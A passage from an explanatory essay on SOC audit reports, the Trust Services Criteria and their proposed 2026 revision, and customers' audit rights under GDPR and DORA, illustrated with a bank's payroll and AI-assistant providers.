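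Management decides which controls belong in the report. ContractPod's management included those it "believes are likely to be relevant" to customers' financial reporting, but the connection is hard to see. Management's assertion refers to a system "for processing user entities' transactions", but according to the description, transactions "are not processed as part of any services provided to clients" within the company's portal. Perhaps the company means contract records in one passage and payments in the other, but a customer should ask the company which it means.

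The connection will exist for some customers. For example, if a company's accountants use the dates that Leah extracts to decide when a rebate is due, a misread date could end up in the accounts. The auditor's opinion does not include Leah's error rate for reading dates. A customer that mainly wants to keep its contracts secret would get better evidence from a SOC 2 report.

The auditor limited the report's intended readers to ContractPod Technologies, the customers that used the system during some or all of the year, and those customers' auditors. A company still deciding whether to buy the software is not an intended reader, although it can download the report from ContractPod's website. The restriction concerns who should rely on the report, so a provider that wants to keep it confidential needs a separate agreement with its readers. Auditors include this restriction because their opinion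 assumes that customers operate certain controls of their own, and an outsider who does not know this may mistake the opinion for a general endorsement.

### The Trust Services Criteria

Providers can write their own objectives for a SOC 1 report. This is tolerable because the customer's auditor knows what the accounts require and will notice if an objective is missing. The same freedom worked badly for security. Zeltser notes in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* that under SAS 70, providers chose which controls to include and auditors evaluated only those. SOC 2 auditors use published criteria instead.

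In a SOC 2 examination, the auditor uses the 2018 description criteria to judge whether the provider has described its system properly, and the 2017 Trust Services Criteria to judge the controls. Prog Leasing (2026), a company that offers lease-to-own services, names both sets in its SOC 2 report for the year to June 2025. The report covers all five categories of the Trust Services Criteria, although providers don't have to cover them all.

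| Category | Number of criteria | What they deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 33 common criteria | Protection against unauthorized access and damage |
| Availability | 3 more | Capacity, backups and recovery |
| Processing integrity | 5 more | Complete, accurate and timely processing |
| Confidentiality | 2 more | Protection and disposal of confidential information |
| Privacy | 18 more | Personal information, from collection to disposal |

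A provider that wants an opinion on security must meet the common criteria, which are also the starting point for every other category. When the AICPA released an earlier draft of the criteria for comment, the accounting firm Sikich explained that the AICPA had combined many overlapping criteria into one set, and that security required no others. A provider that also wants an opinion on availability must meet the 33 common criteria and the three for availability.

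AWS's *New whitepaper available* lists nine groups of common criteria, CC1 to CC9. The first five follow COSO, a framework that US companies widely use for their controls over financial reporting. They deal with how the company is run, including board oversight, risk assessment and the monitoring of controls. The other four cover access, system operations, software changes and the reduction of risks, including those from vendors. Since 17 of the 33 common criteria are in the first five groups, a bank looking for evidence about passwords may have to read past many tests on codes of conduct and organization charts.

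The confidentiality criteria apply to any information that the provider has undertaken to keep confidential, such as a bank's merger plans. The privacy criteria apply only to personal information, but they also cover whether a company tells people how it will use their data and lets them see what it holds on them. A bank's payroll file is both confidential and personal, but the payroll provider may still leave the privacy criteria out of its report on the grounds that the bank, as the employer, deals with the employees.

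Providers can add categories to a SOC 2 audit later. Precisely (2026), a data software company, announced in July that it had extended its audit to privacy. Its earlier reports included no auditor's opinion on privacy, and a procurement form with a single box for "SOC 2" would not have shown whether a report covered it.

Even within a category, the auditor measures the provider largely against its own promises. In a SOC 2 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether controls provided reasonable assurance that the provider achieved its "service commitments and system requirements". Suppose one payroll company promises 99% availability and another promises 99.99%. The first promise allows more than three and a half days of downtime a year and the second about 53 minutes, but both companies could receive a clean opinion on availability. The bank has to read the commitments to know what level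 of service the opinion covers.

### Points of focus

The criteria are general. Under CC6.2, for instance, a provider should remove users' credentials when they are no longer authorized to have access, but the criterion sets no deadline. One provider might allow one working day and another a week, and the auditor must judge whether that is good enough for the service. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) states that applying the criteria takes judgment, and for this reason includes points of focus, which are characteristics an auditor would often expect to find where a provider meets the criterion.

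The AICPA revised the points of focus in October 2022 but did not change the criteria. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* highlights several changes, including accurate diagrams of networks and data flows, an inventory of hardware, and a rule that nobody should approve or test their own software changes. Another change, directly relevant to the bank's former engineer, is that the provider should retrieve its equipment and restrict access at once when remote employees or partners leave.

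Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a provider's controls need not address every point, and that the provider and auditor should determine whether the controls materially meet the criteria. Wolf & Company, an accounting firm, therefore goes too far in calling these points "new control requirements". A provider that never gets laptops back from former staff might still satisfy the auditor if it can lock and erase them remotely. Many providers probably treat the points as a checklist anyway, since adding a control is often easier than arguing with an auditor about why it is unnecessary. The bank can't assume this, so it has to check the report for a control matching any point it cares about.

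### The October 2026 draft

The 2017 criteria with the 2022 points of focus were still current in August 2026, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*. On October 28 the AICPA proposed replacing them and set a January 15, 2027 deadline for comments, according to its announcement, which Targeted News Service carried the next day. If the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements starting on or after December 31, 2027, though providers and auditors may adopt them sooner. If a provider waits until then and its auditor begins a calendar-year engagement in January 2028, customers will not see the resulting Type 2 report until early 2029.

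*AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes a reorganization meant to make the reports easier to read. The AICPA would combine overlapping concepts, drop criteria that auditors no longer need, add requirements in areas that deserve more attention and make the wording consistent. The accounting firm KPMG had expected a move to criteria designed specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3, which it promised to discuss in a webcast on the forthcoming changes, *The future of SOC reporting*. According to IAS Plus' *AICPA Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria*, when the AICPA proposed the existing criteria in 2016, it also meant them for evaluating a company's program for managing cyber risk and for managers who want to assess their own controls.

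The draft does deal with AI. Umesh lists new points of focus on:

- AI governance, the monitoring of models and the management of training data
- prompt manipulation, in which someone words an input so that a model departs from its instructions
- data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data that a model learns from
- the disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions

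These could help the bank because they would give an auditor examining the assistant a published reason to ask about each one. Schellman had already said that the existing criteria were not designed to fully cover AI-specific risks. Schellman has an interest in finding SOC 2 incomplete because it also sells certification under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, but the AICPA's draft suggests it was right.

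But the additions that Umesh lists are points of focus. If points of focus remain optional, a provider could have no control aimed specifically at prompt manipulation and still receive a clean opinion, as long as the auditor thought its other controls met the criterion. The bank would have to read the list of tests to learn whether such a control existed.

The AICPA is also revising the other half of the SOC 2 framework, the criteria for describing a provider's system. O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, reported in November that it was seeking comment on the changes. These criteria matter to customers at least as much, because customers rely on the description to learn which products and subcontractors the auditor's opinion covers.

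### Which systems are in the report

A SOC report covers a system that is usually smaller than the company, and the provider sets the system's boundaries. KPMG's *SOC2* advises providers to list the main services they want evaluated and to choose criteria based on what they have promised clients. It adds that management may discuss these choices with the report's intended readers before hiring the auditor. A large bank could use that discussion to ask for the provider's AI assistant to be included, but a small customer will normally see the scope only when the report arrives.

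In November 2026 the identity verification company Regula announced a SOC 2 Type 2 report covering twelve months. According to Biometric Update's *Regula completes SOC 2 Type II audit for identity verification products*, the auditor examined three named products against the security category only. A customer that uses another Regula product, or wants evidence about privacy, would need a different source. Regula also holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but it covers certain software management and engineering activities, so a customer cannot infer the report's scope from the certificate's.

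A narrow scope can be reasonable because testing costs money, a new product has no history to test, and customers of one service do not want to read a long report about another. Zeltser is more worried about incentives, because a provider that sets the boundary and decides how its controls address each criterion can favor controls likely to produce good evidence. An auditor can object to a boundary that would mislead readers, but has no duty to add every product a particular customer has bought.

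The bank can check whether a report covers the services it uses by comparing the service names in its contract with those in the provider's description. A report on the provider's "Cloud Platform" might cover the servers that run the payroll software but not the payroll software itself or the assistant. If the provider launched the assistant in the autumn, that year's report may not cover it either.

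### Subcontractors and the customer's own controls

A provider that relies on a subcontractor can leave the subcontractor's controls out of its report. This is called a carve-out, and ANS Group uses one for Microsoft Azure. The alternative is the inclusive method, in which the provider's description also covers the subcontractor's relevant controls and the auditor tests them. The subcontractor must then cooperate with the audit and sign its own assertion.

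The inclusive method gives the customer one report on the whole service, but it is practical mainly when the provider and its subcontractor are closely connected. An infrastructure company with thousands of business customers will not admit each customer's auditor. ContractPod also runs on Azure and carves Azure out of its report.

After a carve-out, the customer has to assemble the evidence itself. Suppose a bank's payroll company assumes that its infrastructure provider guards the data centers and erases old disks before disposal. The bank should get the infrastructure provider's own report and check that it tests both controls. It should also compare the periods the two reports cover. If the payroll company's report runs to December 31 and the infrastructure provider's ends on September 30, the bank has no test results for either control for the last three months of the year. The infrastructure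 provider may also have carved out subcontractors of its own. Because the bank has no contract with the infrastructure provider, it may have trouble getting anything more than that provider's SOC 3 report.

In general, a supplier counts as a subcontractor for this purpose if the provider needs the supplier's controls, in combination with its own, to meet the objectives or criteria in the report. A supplier can therefore count in one report on a product but not in another. ContractPod's auditor named only Azure in the opinion, even though the description lists OpenAI among the technologies behind Leah. Leaving out OpenAI might be reasonable in a report on financial reporting, but a customer reading a SOC 2 report on confidentiality would want to know whether OpenAI receives the text of the customer's contracts, and who has tested what OpenAI does with it.

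The customer remains responsible for the complementary user entity controls, which ContractPod's auditor, like ANS Group's, did not evaluate. For example, a payroll company might reasonably expect the bank to approve changes in pay before uploading them and to compare each month's payroll total with its own records. Cloud companies use a similar "shared responsibility" model. AWS, for example, secures its infrastructure, and customers secure what they build on it.

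If the bank does neither, a clean opinion is of limited use. For example, a clerk at the bank could add an invented employee to the upload, and the provider's controls might then process the fraudulent salary accurately and on time. The bank should assign every item on the provider's list of customer controls to a named employee. Any item that nobody will take on is a weakness in the bank's own controls, which the provider's auditor will not find.

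### All three reports at the bank

Suppose the bank now has a SOC 1 on the payroll service, a SOC 2 covering security and availability for both payroll and the assistant, and a SOC 3 based on the same examination as the SOC 2. All three reports cover the same year and have clean opinions.

The SOC 1 is the best evidence of whether the software computes overtime correctly. The provider would normally set an objective that payroll calculations are complete and accurate, and the auditor might recalculate some payslips or check that somebody approved each change to the tax tables. This supports the payroll expense in the bank's accounts but does not guarantee that any one employee's pay is correct. The SOC 2 would help only if the provider had included processing integrity in its scope.

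The SOC 2 report is more useful for checking access to the payroll file. The bank can read how the provider grants and removes access, and what the auditor found in the sample. The report doesn't show who opened the bank's file in March, so to find that out the bank needs the provider's logs or an audit right broad enough to cover them.

If the payroll service failed on payday, the bank could look at the availability tests in the SOC 2, such as those of backups and recovery exercises. ContractPod's SOC 1 also has headings for availability and backups, but a SOC 1 auditor considers these for their effect on customers' financial reporting. The bank would still have to check its contract to see how quickly the provider had promised to restore service.

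When a bank's AI assistant quotes a customer the wrong card fee, the bank's ledger still shows the fee actually charged, so the mistake would normally fall outside a SOC 1. A SOC 2 on security and availability covers who can change the assistant and whether it is running, but not whether its answers are correct. Adding processing integrity might not cover the mistake either, because the auditor would look at what the provider had committed to. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, leave customers to evaluate the model's outputs. A bank with a similar contract would have to test the assistant's answers about fees itself.

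This SOC 2 report also doesn't establish what happens to the transcripts of customers' conversations. The security tests address whether outsiders can access them. To learn how long the provider keeps them and whether it disposes of them as promised, the bank would want a report that covers the confidentiality or privacy category and includes the assistant in the system boundary.

The SOC 3 gives the bank the name of the system, the categories, the period and the auditor's opinion. Exceptions that did not change the opinion, such as two late account closures, would appear only in the SOC 2. The bank might reasonably use SOC 3 reports to shortlist payroll companies before signing a confidentiality agreement with any of them. It should ask for the full SOC 2 before handing over the payroll file.

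## Why providers offer reports instead of audits

A provider can usually defend offering a SOC 2 report to a customer that requests an audit. A single examination by specialists replaces many duplicate audits, keeps outsiders away from other customers' data, and gives buyers results they can compare. It also leaves the provider's engineers free to run the service. A customer such as a bank may still suspect that the provider refuses an audit simply because it can. ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, reports that cloud providers usually refuse customer-led audits and prefer periodic audits by independent firms.

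### One check or a thousand

The economics of banking has a formal version of the cost argument. *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1984) explains banks as a way to reduce the cost of monitoring borrowers. Diamond's simplified version, *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (1996), gives the example of a borrower who needs $1 million from 10,000 investors with $100 each. Checking on the borrower's business costs $200. If every investor did it, they would spend $2 million to protect a $1 million loan, so none would. A bank that lends on their behalf can check once, but the investors must give the bank a reason to check properly.

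The same reasoning applies to customers of a cloud provider. If n customers each spend K on checking the provider, they spend nK in total. One shared check costs K plus D, where D is the cost of keeping the checker honest. The shared check is cheaper when D < (n − 1)K.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a check costs $50,000 and D is $450,000 a year, which covers supervising the accountants and the expected losses when supervision fails.

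| Customers | Separate checks | One shared check |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| 10 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 100 | $5 million | $500,000 |
| 1,000 | $50 million | $500,000 |

With 1,000 customers, the shared check is cheaper as long as D stays below $49.95 million, more than a hundred times the assumed figure.

That comparison overstates the report's savings because it assumes that every customer would otherwise pay for an audit. Diamond's condition is stricter, requiring K + D to be no more than the cost of separate checks and no more than S, the total that checking saves. If checking spares the 1,000 customers an average of $2,000 a year each in expected losses, S is $2 million. A typical customer would not spend $50,000 to save $2,000, so it would go unprotected without the report. A provider that claims to save its customers $50 million in audits is therefore counting audits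 that most of them would not have ordered. The shared check is still worthwhile if D is no more than $1.95 million.

The result also depends on customers asking the same questions. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 customers are banks that must each spend $20,000 to learn about an AI assistant the report leaves out. That adds $1 million, for a total of $1.5 million, which is still far below $50 million. The case for a shared report therefore holds when customers have different questions, but this variation weakens the claim that the report makes audits unnecessary. If a bank offers to pay for its own audit, including the provider's staff time, it presumably expects the answers to be worth the price. Under the formula, the provider has no reason to refuse, so only costs that the bank's payment would not cover could justify a refusal.

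The other assumption, that the delegation cost D stays small, is harder to apply outside banking. Diamond's banker promises depositors a fixed repayment and loses the bank if the repayment falls short, so depositors only need to check whether they have been paid. For a bank with two loans, Diamond puts D at about $141,000 per loan, against a saving of $200,000. As the bank adds independent loans, its chance of failing shrinks and D approaches zero.

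Customers who rely on an accountant have no such signal. A careless examination and a thorough one can both end in a clean opinion, the accountant does not share the bank's loss if the payroll file leaks, and the provider pays the accountant's fee. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients may well fear for its reputation, but Diamond's proof that diversification reduces D does not cover that incentive. Whether reputation and regulators have the same effect is an empirical question.

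### Outsiders on shared systems

The bank's payment might not cover the risk to other customers. McGillivray (2016), in *FedRAMP, Contracts, and the U.S. Federal Government's Move to Cloud Computing*, notes that malicious users can exploit weaknesses in the software that separates customers on shared machines. An auditor with too much access could also see another customer's records by accident. According to ACC Docket, this worry is why providers accept independent audit firms more readily than customers' own staff.

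If each outside audit has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing another customer's data, a provider that admits 1,000 auditors a year has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of at least one exposure. Charging a bank for its audit would not help a hospital whose patient records the bank's auditor had seen.

But if only ten customers a year want an audit, the chance falls to about 1%. Many of the bank's questions don't require access to customer data. For example, an auditor checking when the provider closed a former engineer's account needs only the provider's own personnel and access records, and the provider can hide everything else on the screen. The accountant who writes the SOC 2 report is also an outsider, so the provider must already have a way to admit outsiders safely. The danger justifies restricting what an auditor may see and copy, but not refusing every audit.

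Providers also give security as a reason for withholding other evidence. SIFMA reports that providers may offer only summaries of their business continuity plans and test results, citing security and confidentiality. A full plan could help an attacker, but it could also show that the last recovery exercise failed. A customer that sees only the summary cannot tell which of these concerns led the provider to withhold the rest.

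Individual audits would also burden a provider's staff. If 1,000 customers each sent auditors for two days a year, a provider with 250 working days a year would host an average of eight audit teams every working day. Its engineers would be answering auditors' questions instead of fixing faults. Customers' demands could also conflict, for example if one auditor wanted access logs kept for seven years and another wanted them deleted after ninety days. Ahmed, of Microsoft, explains that a cloud service may share its resources among millions of customers, so its business model depends on scale and consistency. SIFMA wants "unfettered and unconditional" audit rights for its members, yet concedes that on-site inspections for every customer may be challenging.

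But eight teams a day is a worst case. Standard audit clauses already discourage casual visits with annual limits and charges for staff time, and a provider could also make customers join a queue. If providers admitted only customers with a specific question and the money to pursue it, they would have few visitors to manage.

### Who tests better, and who can compare

A small firm with no security staff would probably learn less from a day with the provider's access records than an accountant who tests such records every week. The firm might not think to ask, for example, whether the list of departing employees includes contractors. For this firm, the accountant's report is better evidence than its own audit would be, even if both were free.

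A large bank may employ more security specialists than the accounting firm assigns to the whole examination, and it knows which of its own data would do the most harm if exposed. A customer without such staff can hire specialists, and Microsoft's terms require an accredited outside firm for customer audits. The need for expertise is therefore a reason to use a qualified tester, but not a reason to let the provider choose the tester or decide what to test.

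Reports have a clearer advantage before the sale, because an audit right starts with the contract and can't help a company that is still choosing among five payroll providers. SOC 2 reports follow published criteria, and the company can read all five before it signs a contract. *Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (2012), based on interviews with cloud providers, their customers and others in the market, found that providers were embracing standards and certifications that help with legal certainty and compliance, especially for small and medium-sized customers.

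Reports allow only a rough comparison of providers, since each provider sets its own scope and commitments. A report that helps a bank choose a provider is also not a substitute for an audit two years later. SIFMA's members expect SOC 2 reports from the provider in addition to their own audit rights.

### Do providers refuse because they can?

Five companies held nearly 77% of the world market for rented computing infrastructure in 2018, according to Lynn's *Dear Cloud, I Think We Have Trust Issues* (2021). Lynn writes that most cloud contracts are standard texts that customers accept with a click, and that only the largest companies and governments get exceptions. Sellers in that position can refuse audit rights even without a good reason.

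Business Law Today's *SaaS Agreements* (2021), a guide to contracts for online software, reports that many providers refuse to negotiate their templates. They defend the templates as industry standard and, repeating the cost argument, as a reflection of low margins and shared services. Some templates may also lack audit rights because they were based on consumer contracts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing Evolving Contracting Practices* (2014), a law firm's guide, notes that drafters often modeled business agreements on consumer ones, and consumers are unlikely to ask to inspect a data center.

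Cost and bargaining power are hard to separate by looking at large customers, because both explanations predict that these customers will get better terms. A large bank has more to lose, so an audit is more likely to be worth the price, and the bank also brings in more revenue. A small clinic with very sensitive records would be a better test. If cost decides, the clinic should get an audit once it offers to pay for one, but if bargaining power decides, it will still get the standard contract. Business Law Today notes that most cloud providers modify their applications only for very large customers, which suggests that the clinic would get the standard contract. Cost could still be part of the reason, since lawyers and engineers have to work out any special arrangement, and a small account may never bring in enough to cover their time.

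The US government is about as large a customer as a provider could have. McGillivray obtained federal agencies' cloud contracts through freedom of information requests to see whether the government's purchasing power won it better terms. Some contracts lacked basic terms such as service level agreements, which set out how well the service must perform. This is limited evidence that size alone does not win concessions, because agencies sign their own contracts and a missing clause does not show whether anyone asked for it. It is also ten years old and bears only indirectly on audit rights.

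Providers' treatment of regulated customers is more revealing, because an audit takes as much of the provider's time whether or not a law requires it. A provider that calls customer audits unworkable but lets banks audit it because it would otherwise lose their business has shown that it can manage some audits. According to Software Contract Negotiation, an advice site for software buyers, the largest cloud companies start by permitting no customer audits, but limited audits are increasingly standard for regulated buyers and available to some others who negotiate. The site is a weak source. A provider could also fairly reply that it can handle audits by a few hundred banks but not by every customer.

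The two explanations lead to different predictions for only some small vendors. In the invented example above, separate audits cost less than a report if the vendor has fewer than ten customers. A software company with five clients should therefore allow audits, and it would probably have to anyway if one of the clients was a large bank. A young company with 200 customers should offer a report on cost alone, but if it badly needs a large bank's business, it may grant the bank an audit as well. We would learn more from a survey of such companies' contracts than from another study of the largest providers.

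Some evidence supports the cost explanation. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, advises financial companies that they can expect more tailored terms for a private cloud, which serves a single organization, than for a public one. It says they cannot reasonably expect "full-blown outsourcing provisions for a discount price". If one provider sells both, its market power is much the same in each case, and the main difference is how many customers share the systems.

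*Negotiating Cloud Contracts* partly supports this. It concludes that terms won in large deals are likely to filter down to other customers, and that different terms are emerging at different prices. A provider relying on bargaining power alone would have no reason to extend a concession to customers who could not demand it. Providers may do so because the first such arrangement is expensive and later ones are cheap, or because they compete with each other. Customers negotiated most over liability, service levels, data protection and security, termination, changes to the service, and intellectual property. Audit rights are not listed separately, though they may have come up in the talks on security. Customers may have preferred compensation after a failure to the chance of spotting one beforehand, or they may have thought they could not get audit rights.

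Banks behave as if bargaining power matters. The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), whose members include financial firms and their trade associations, wrote *Cloud Outsourcing Issues and Considerations* (2024) with the American Bankers Association. The paper covers cloud contracts and lists "contract negotiation dynamics" among the problems it addresses. FSSCC shared a draft with AWS, Google Cloud, IBM and Microsoft and held two meetings to discuss it. Firms that could each buy the terms they wanted would have less need to work together on this. ABA Banking Journal (2025) describes a tool that sorts the risks in cloud contracts into 16 categories. Under audits, it warns that customers without sufficient rights cannot get the information they need to validate the provider's controls.

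Cost explains why providers offer a report first and why most small customers get nothing else. It does not explain why a provider would refuse an audit by a bank that will pay for it and accept supervision. Bargaining power is a more convincing explanation for that refusal.

### What the two sides settle for

Most compromises keep the report and add something for customers it does not satisfy. The cheapest is to change the next report. SIFMA describes contracts under which the bank can require the provider to include missing requirements in its next audit. If the report omits the AI assistant, one additional set of tests would serve every customer that uses the assistant. But a bank that notices the omission in January may wait more than a year for a Type 2 report that covers the assistant.

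SIFMA also recommends terms for problems that a report does reveal. The provider gets a fixed period to correct any material non-compliance, and the bank may leave without penalty if the provider fails to do so. Leaving is a poor remedy, though, when moving the payroll takes a year. SIFMA also suggests that a company officer sign a statement each year that the provider meets its security obligations, and that knowledgeable staff be available to discuss the details. Talking to staff may be more useful than the signed statement, since the bank can ask follow-up questions. Some banks may also want to run their own attack tests. SIFMA expects them to accept conditions on these tests, as long as the contract spells out the conditions.

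Software Contract Negotiation describes a "managed audit," in which the customer asks the provider to carry out specific procedures, reads its audit reports in confidence, and keeps the right to a fuller audit if a regulator requires one. For example, a bank could ask the provider to compare the date each engineer left with the date it closed that engineer's account. If the provider's own staff do the comparison, the bank is still relying on the provider's word, so it would do better to have an accountant do it and report the findings.

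An audit right that applies only after an incident is much cheaper than an annual one. Diamond makes the same point about lenders. If they can commit to checking only when the borrower fails to pay in full, the expected cost is K times the chance of default. For 1,000 customers, with audits at $50,000 each and a 2% yearly chance of an incident that affects them all, the expected cost is $1 million a year, compared with $50 million for annual audits. After an incident, though, all 1,000 customers may want to send auditors in the same week, when the engineers are busiest. A sensible contract might provide for one shared investigation first, then individual audits for customers with unanswered questions.

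An incident clause is weakest against failures that the customer may not notice. A bank may never learn that a former engineer has been reading its payroll file, whereas the lenders in Diamond's model can see when a payment is short.

A qualified opinion in the SOC report is another possible trigger. Its advantage is that the accountant, not the provider, decides whether the condition is met. Since a clean opinion can come with exceptions, the clause should name the exceptions that matter to the bank, such as any failure to remove privileged access. It should also cover late reports and reports that leave out a service the bank uses. However, if a qualified opinion would trigger audits by 50 banks, the provider has one more reason to press its accountant for a clean one, which raises D.

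Supervised visits most directly address the worry about other customers' data. An employee of the provider operates the access system while the bank's auditor watches, asks questions and takes notes, without logging in or copying anything. The provider can mask other customers' names. The auditor must choose which departures to look up, because a provider that picked the 25 cases itself could pick only good ones. The bank would pay for the employee's time. An afternoon might be enough to answer a question about one engineer's password.

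## When the law requires audit rights all the same

European law gives some customers a right to audit their provider, which the provider cannot satisfy with a report alone. Every company that hands personal data to a provider has this right, and banks and other financial firms have a stronger one for their most important services. US bank regulators encourage banks to obtain audit rights but leave more of the decision to the bank.

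Suppose a bank has its provider's Type 2 SOC 2 report, with a clean opinion on security, but wants to send an auditor to check how the provider closes departing engineers' accounts. The provider refuses the visit, saying the report already covers this. Whether the bank can insist depends on which law applies.

### Personal data

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, the bank is the "controller" of its payroll file and the provider is a "processor" acting on the bank's instructions. Article 28(3)(h) requires their contract to oblige the provider to give the bank all the information necessary to demonstrate compliance with Article 28, and to "allow for and contribute to audits, including inspections" by the bank or an auditor it appoints. The article makes no exception for a provider with a recent report.

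Under Article 28(5), a provider may use an approved code of conduct or certification as "an element" in showing that it offers sufficient guarantees. But that paragraph refers to the rules on choosing a provider and its subcontractors, not to the audit right in paragraph 3. A certificate can therefore help the bank justify its choice of provider, but it does not entitle the provider to refuse an audit later. A SOC 2 report is neither an approved code nor an approved certification, so the bank can treat it only as ordinary evidence.

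The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explained its reading of the GDPR in *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2020), finalized in July 2021. Byte Back's *Analyzing the EDPB's Guidelines on Article 28 Data Processing Agreements* (2020) notes that customers have a duty to vet providers and should be able to prove that they did. External audit reports and ISO certificates can be part of that proof. The duty continues after signing, and the board expects customers to check again at suitable intervals, with audits and inspections where appropriate.

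The board also lets the provider propose an auditor but leaves the final choice to the customer, who may contest the scope, method and results of the audit. Under the AWS clause, the customer exercises its audit right by instructing AWS to commission its usual annual audit, which is hard to reconcile with the board's reading. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and a provider could argue that a customer who accepted the clause had chosen the auditor in advance.

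The bank has a good case for an audit but a weaker one for visiting the data center. The EDPB expects the bank and the provider to discuss in good faith whether a visit is needed. The European Commission's June 2021 model contract for processors allows audits to include visits and lets the customer consider the provider's certifications when deciding on an audit. The provider can reasonably propose a supervised video session instead of a visit, and it can ask the bank to read the report first. If it refuses to allow any audit, it breaches the contract that Article 28 requires.

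Authorities can fine companies up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Article 28. But the bank would have to complain or sue to enforce its audit right, and either could easily take longer than waiting for the next SOC 2 report.

### Services that support critical functions

Since January 2025, financial firms in the EU have also had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). It covers information and communication technology (ICT) services, including cloud computing. Article 30 requires certain terms in every ICT contract, and further terms, including the audit right, in contracts for services that support a "critical or important function". Roughly, this is a function whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, operations or legal compliance.

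The bank has to make that classification itself. It might decide that payroll is not critical, because it could survive a few days of late salaries. An assistant that answers questions about card fees probably isn't critical either. For those two services, the bank would then have to rely on the GDPR. If it also runs its customers' payments on the provider's cloud, that service would almost certainly be critical.

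AI services are not exempt from legal requirements for audit rights. In July 2026 the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, issued a statement on the risks of the most advanced AI models. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, the statement imposes no new duties on AI companies, but it reinforces the terms financial firms must put in their contracts, including audit and inspection rights.

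For a critical function, the contract must include "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" for the bank, a third party it appoints, and its supervisor. They may also copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the provider's operations. No other contract or internal policy may impede these rights in practice. A standard addendum that allows audits only when reports prove inadequate would be hard to defend under that rule.

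The provider's best argument is that the parties may agree on "alternative assurance levels" if an audit affects other clients' rights. But the bank must agree, and the provider must identify an effect on other clients, which is hard to do for records of its own engineers' accounts.

A question submitted to EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, objects to the word "unrestricted" as "very troublesome" and argues that it appears to contradict a law on communication services. One law could require a provider that is also a telecommunications company to open its records while another forbids it. Agreeing on alternative assurance might solve this where the secrecy rule protects other clients, but DORA does not mention this kind of conflict.

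DORA allows one close substitute for a customer's own audit. A microenterprise, which has fewer than ten employees and a small turnover or balance sheet, may agree with the provider to delegate its audit rights to an independent third party that the provider appoints. The microenterprise can then ask that third party for information and assurance at any time. The EU's legislators evidently considered letting the provider choose the auditor and allowed it only for these firms.

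These contract rules bind the bank rather than the provider. If the bank signed a contract for its payment systems without the audit clause, the bank has breached DORA. If the contract has the clause and the provider refuses the visit, the provider has breached the contract. DORA requires the contract to let the bank terminate for a significant breach, or if the arrangement prevents the bank's supervisor from supervising the bank effectively. The bank must also have a tested plan for leaving, which it needs to make a threat to terminate credible.

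### Eight conditions for relying on a report

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) sets out how financial firms must write and apply their policy on contracts for critical functions. Before signing, a firm must assess whether the provider agrees to terms that make audits possible in practice, including on site. A provider that refuses all on-site audits during negotiations therefore gives the firm a reason to choose another provider.

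Once the service is running, the bank can use its own auditors, join a pooled audit, or, where appropriate, use certificates and the provider's audit reports. Under an explanatory text published by the Council of the EU, the bank's own or appointed auditors are the default and the other methods are optional. The bank may not "over time rely solely" on certificates and reports, and it must meet eight conditions to use them.

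| Condition | What it means for the bank's SOC 2 report |
|---|---|
| The bank is satisfied with the provider's audit plan | The bank needs to know what the auditor will test next, as well as what it tested last year |
| The scope covers the systems and key controls the bank has identified | A report on the cloud platform may leave out the payment software |
| The bank assesses the content continually and checks that it is not obsolete | Reading the opinion alone is not enough |
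| Key systems and controls will be in future versions | The bank needs a commitment from the provider |
| The bank is satisfied with the auditor's aptitude | The bank must look into the accounting firm |
| The audit follows recognized standards and tests whether key controls operated effectively | A Type 2 report can qualify, but a Type 1 cannot |
| The bank has a contractual right to request changes in scope | The provider's standard terms may not include one |
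| The bank has a contractual right to individual and pooled audits at its discretion | If the provider's contract rules out visits, the bank fails this condition |

A good Type 2 report can largely meet the conditions on scope, standards and testing. But under the last condition, the bank may use the report only if it has an audit right, so it cannot agree to the provider's request to accept the report instead of that right.

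DORA does not define "over time". A bank could probably rely on the SOC 2 report this year and audit next year, because DORA lets it set the frequency of audits in advance according to risk. A bank that had relied only on reports for ten years would have trouble defending itself. Between those cases, the bank and its supervisor have to use judgment. A provider may reasonably ask why the bank has chosen this year for a visit, and the bank must have an answer, because DORA also requires it to decide in advance which areas to audit.

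### Pooled audits

In a pooled audit, several customers jointly examine the provider, using their own staff or an auditor they appoint. This keeps much of the saving from a shared report while giving customers control over the auditor and the questions. Suppose 20 banks would each spend €50,000 on their own audit. One larger audit at €200,000 would cost each of them €10,000, and the provider would host one team instead of 20.

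Each bank gives up some control in return. The group has to agree on the scope, so a bank that is the only one using the provider's AI assistant may not get it included. The banks must also arrange to share findings without exposing weaknesses to attackers. Under the delegated regulation, each bank remains responsible for its own oversight, including matters the pooled audit did not cover, and keeps its right to an individual audit. DORA also requires banks to check that the pool's auditors have the skills for a technically complex service. A group can meet this requirement more easily because its members can share the cost of specialists.

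Google and AWS have both announced the completion of pooled audits by the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, an association of European financial firms. Such audits are evidently possible even at the largest providers. But the announcements came from the audited companies and omitted the findings. Another bank would want to know before joining whether the group found problems that the SOC 2 auditors had missed, and it cannot learn that from the announcements.

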